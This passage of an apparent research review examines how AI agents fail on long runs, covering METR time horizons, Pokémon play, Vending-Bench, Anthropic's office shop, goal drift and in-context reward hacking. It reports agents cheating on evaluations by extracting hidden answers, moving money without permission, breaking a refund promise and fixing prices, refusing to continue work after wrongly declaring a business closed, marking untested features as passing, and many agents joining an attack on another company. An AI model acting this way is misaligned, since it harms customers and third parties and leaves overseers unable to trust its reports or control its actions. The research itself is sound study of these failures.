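The argument about generalisation is harder to settle. Lampinen and colleagues found that models often drew better inferences from facts in the prompt than from facts they had been fine-tuned on, which counts against Patel's view that the weights generalise better. But each set of facts was small enough for the model to read at once. In *Continual-ARC*, memory helped most when it contained a program for the same puzzle the agent was given again, which is closer to remembering a solution than to getting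 better at puzzles.

Others doubt that the question matters as much as either side suggests. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform the world even without continual learning. Some designs fall between the two positions. Google's Titans architecture, for example, keeps the main model fixed while a small attached network updates its weights during use.

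Whether Douglas's forecast is right depends partly on what counts as a solution. Anthropic's memory research of November 2026 still stored lessons in files and left Claude's weights unchanged. For Patel, that would leave the main problem unsolved, but on Amodei's view it may be enough for most work.

Lorica reports an experiment in which a model with 9 billion weights trained on experience with guidance from a stronger model. When two users shared the model being trained, its success rate on unseen puzzles rose from about 18% to 62%. Part of this gain came from learning to use the agent software rather than from getting better at the puzzles themselves.

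## Observations of agents on long runs

Few of the experiments described so far went beyond a few hundred steps, and most used tasks designed to show what caused a mistake. Deployed agents can run for thousands of steps on tasks that were not designed this way, so a failure that looks like self-conditioning or conversational inertia may have another cause.

### How long a task models can complete

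The best-documented failures come from models of 2024 and 2025, and later models can do far more. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this progress with the 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. The horizon for OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

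To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to an agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks. If $t$ is the time a task takes a person, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as giving Mythos Preview about 4 hours at 80% reliability. If $h$ is exactly 16 hours, that makes $\beta$ equal to 1, and the odds of success are simply $h/t$. They would be 4 to 1 for a four-hour task, even for a 16-hour task and 1 to 2 for a 32-hour task.

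These figures are rough. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

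Tasks that take people longer are usually harder too, so a falling success rate on longer tasks doesn't show that a long history does harm. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that difficulty explains the fall. METR runs each task about six times. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of going wrong somewhere along the way, all six would have the same outcome on only 3% of tasks, rather than two thirds.

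Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

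Agents also succeed less often on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. Naam estimates that the tasks agents can complete with 80% reliability are 16 minutes long for OpenAI's internal work, after his own adjustment, and nine minutes long for Google's. These figures are lower than those on METR's chart partly because METR times people who are new to each task, and they work more slowly than an employee who knows the project. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are also scored automatically and seldom penalize mistakes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met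 Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Repeated actions and false beliefs in Pokémon

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (Comanici and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the earliest detailed accounts of a very long run. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to Pokémon Blue. The model finished the game in about 813 hours, and in about 406 on a second run. Its context window holds a million tokens, but once the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans.

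The agent also kept acting on false information. Gemini spent many hours looking for tea in Pokémon Blue, which has no such item. In a later remake, guards let the player through in exchange for tea, but in Blue they accept an ordinary drink from a vending machine. The mistake probably came from training text about the remake rather than from the agent's history. But the agent's goals and summaries went back into its prompt, and a false statement in them could take a very long time to undo. Google's researchers call this "context poisoning".

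For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game. That run took half as long, but he had also changed other parts of the program, so the improvement can't be attributed to the instruction. The repetition has other possible causes. Pokémon requires a lot of it, and a player who can't solve a maze will walk the same corridors whatever is in the prompt. Models may also be worse at finding information in long texts, even texts they did not write.

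An emulator can save and reload the game, so a proper test would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could restart the agent many times from one position with different histories: its full record, an equally long record from another player who had reached the same position, and the agent's own summary with the sentence about tea removed. If the agent played as badly with the other player's record as with its own, the length of the record would explain the bad play better than self-imitation.

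### A simulated vending machine

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because people could split them up and solve them separately. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on something closer to that case, a long series of easy jobs that share one history. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, filling the machine through a helper program and setting prices. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. Its prompt holds the latest 30,000 tokens, and it can keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

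The table gives the results for six of the nine models and for one person who played once. The last two columns give averages over the five runs.

| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Day when sales stopped | Day when the prompt was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | did not stop | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
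| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The same model could run the business well once and ruin it the next time. Many of the failures began with a small misunderstanding. For example, a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they could still come later that day. It told the helper to fill the machine, and the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, noticed that the daily fee continued and reported it to the FBI as a crime. It answered later reminders to continue by saying that the business no longer existed.

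In o3-mini's worst run, the agent wrote that it would use the tool for moving to the next day but didn't use the required format, so nothing happened. It was unable to call a tool for about 1,300 messages. This looks very much like conversational inertia, since each failed reply was a template for the next. It could also be a weakness in calling tools that would have appeared even with a clean history.

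Backlund and Petersson argue that a full prompt doesn't explain the collapses. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its prompt filled up, and across the nine models the correlation between the day the prompt filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. That correlation is weak evidence, though, because it depends on one unusual model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to 0.81 without it. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that full prompts cause failure, because a model that uses many messages per simulated day takes fewer days both to fill its prompt and to reach the 2,000-message limit.

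A test of GPT-4o mini with different amounts of history provides better evidence. The model did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000, but its performance also declined over time with only 10,000. So the agents can fail without a very long prompt. The content of the prompt could still be to blame. A sliding window removes old text, but an agent that keeps announcing the end of its business puts the same false belief back with every message.

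A controlled test would copy the whole simulation when the agent first wrongly assumes that a delivery has arrived. One copy would continue unchanged, a second would have the false sentence corrected, and a third would keep the sentence but lose the older history. Each would need many repetitions because even runs with identical setups varied so much. Another version could make deliveries arrive before the agent's day begins, to measure how much of the trouble comes from the simulator's delivery timing.

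Newer models have largely stopped collapsing in this way. Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, released a second version that lasts a simulated year, and *AutoVend* (2026) mentions an Arena version in which several agents compete, each with one machine. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. These amounts aren't comparable with those in the table because the rules changed.

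### Shops with real customers

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent kept notes because its full history would not have fitted in its prompt. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it sold metal cubes below cost and gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

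The decision may have dropped out of the agent's prompt, or dozens of earlier discounts may have outweighed it. The agent's training may also have contributed, because customers kept asking for discounts and developers train chat models to be helpful to the person they are talking to. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could send the same request to several copies of the agent with identical notes and prices, varying only whether their histories contained discounts, refusals or unrelated sales.

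On another occasion the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. It returned to normal after recording an imaginary meeting with Anthropic's security staff, in which it supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fools' joke. So a false entry in the history can apparently end a confusion as well as prolong one, though nobody reran the episode without that entry.

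In a second phase, the shop mostly made a profit. By then Anthropic had switched to newer models, given the agent better tools for tracking costs and customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic thinks these checks are important, but it made all the changes together. Running the old model with the new tools would show how much of the first shop's losses came from poor tools.

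### Drift away from an assigned goal

Goal drift means that an agent moves away from the objective it received, which is different from pursuing that objective badly. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured drift in a simulated stock market by giving an agent a goal at the start and then exposing it to competing ones. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, and drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the prompt. Both increased with context length, so the correlation can't show that one caused the other.

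*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which mostly kept to their goal even under pressure. The researchers then started the same models from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Many continued the drift, and of the models tested only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently. This is an altered-history experiment, so it is stronger evidence than the observations of games and shops. The result also matters in practice because developers often have a cheap model begin a job and a better one finish it.

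If the weaker agent has spent the fund's money on the wrong shares, its successor inherits those shares along with the transcript, and may have to sell at a loss to return to the goal. The successor might also reasonably take the earlier trades as a sign that the client had approved them. A cleaner comparison would hand over the same shares with and without the transcript, and state in both cases that the original goal still applied.

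### Optimising a measure through feedback

An agent can also cause harm while keeping to its goal and learning from its history as intended. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote social media posts to make them more engaging, using its earlier posts and their results. Both engagement and toxicity rose over the rounds. In the other case, an agent tries to pay a bill, gets an error because the account holds too little money, and moves money from another account without permission.

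A single attempt might reveal neither problem, because the first post may be harmless and the agent looks for another source of money only after the error. The history contributes, since the model can see from it what raised the score or blocked the payment. But the instruction is also at fault, because it sets engagement as the goal and omits what the user wants to avoid. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experimenter could have one model rewrite its posts the same number of times with the scores shuffled. If those posts became just as toxic, repeated rewriting would be enough to explain the toxicity.

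These were models from 2024 or earlier, but strong models can still maximise a score at other people's expense. In the second version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and when competing with other agents it arranged to fix prices. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so it was arguably following instructions, which makes this poor evidence of drift. Repeating the runs with an added instruction to deal honestly would show how much its behaviour depended on the wording of the prompt.

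### Messages between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's action becomes another's observation. This weakens a safeguard that Ortega and colleagues proposed, in which a model does not treat its own actions as evidence. A message from another agent still counts as evidence because it comes from outside, even if the sender has the same weights and was guessing.

If an agent starts with even odds on a claim and receives ten independent reports supporting it, each 70% likely to be right, the odds should rise to about 4,800 to 1. They should rise to only 7 to 3 if nine of the reports repeat the first. An agent that can't tell which reports are independent may therefore become very sure of something that only one other agent worked out.

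METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation shared more than 70,000 messages and files during a security test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Each agent could therefore act on plans and claims that were not in its own earlier history. But the messages may not explain everything the agents had in common, because the agents also faced the same kind of test and the same scoring. At Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler together. When they tried to compile one large program, the shared task was enough to make them all run into the same bug and overwrite one another's fixes.

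The effect of messages would be easier to measure if experimenters started groups of agents from identical states and let agents message each other in only some of the groups. In a third condition, agents could receive messages from an unrelated task, to check whether extra messages change what agents do regardless of content. Experimenters would have to compare groups rather than individual agents, since agents that read each other's messages aren't independent cases.

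Conversations between agents can also drift off topic without outside pressure. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop, a second agent served as chief executive, and the two sometimes exchanged messages through the night about "eternal transcendence". The executive was supposed to control spending, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on Claude, so the executive may have had the same inclination as the agent it managed.

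### Restarting from a progress file

Developers can act before researchers settle these causes. On long programming jobs, they often end the session regularly and start a new one with an almost empty prompt, relying on files that record the state of the work. Anthropic described such a system in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025).

The first session doesn't try to build the program. It writes a list of the features that the program needs, more than 200 in Anthropic's example of a chat website, and marks every one as failing. It also creates a script that starts the program, a progress file and a version history that can undo changes. Each later session then follows the same routine:

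1. Read the progress file and the recent changes.
2. Start the program and check that it still works.
3. Choose one unfinished feature and build it.
4. Test the feature as a user would, and only then mark it as passing.
5. Save the changes and update the progress file.

Without this structure, Claude tended to attempt too much at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Late in a project, Claude might start a new session, see how much had been done, and declare the job finished. The feature list makes this mistake less likely because the agent can check its progress against specific items instead of relying on a general impression.

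A progress file can be wrong, like any stored memory, but unlike an ordinary summary, it can be checked by running the program in the next session. A false belief about a feature should therefore be corrected sooner than the belief about tea in Pokémon, if the tests cover that feature. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes marked features as complete without testing them properly, and that tools for operating a web browser helped.

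Carlini's agents also started each session afresh and kept progress files. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel. A long project therefore doesn't need one continuous history. We can't tell from this project whether the restarts made the agents more accurate, because Carlini also supplied extensive tests and never ran the project as a single conversation. A fair comparison would give two agents the same files, tests and total budget, clear the old transcript for only one of them at each session boundary, and count the working features each finished.
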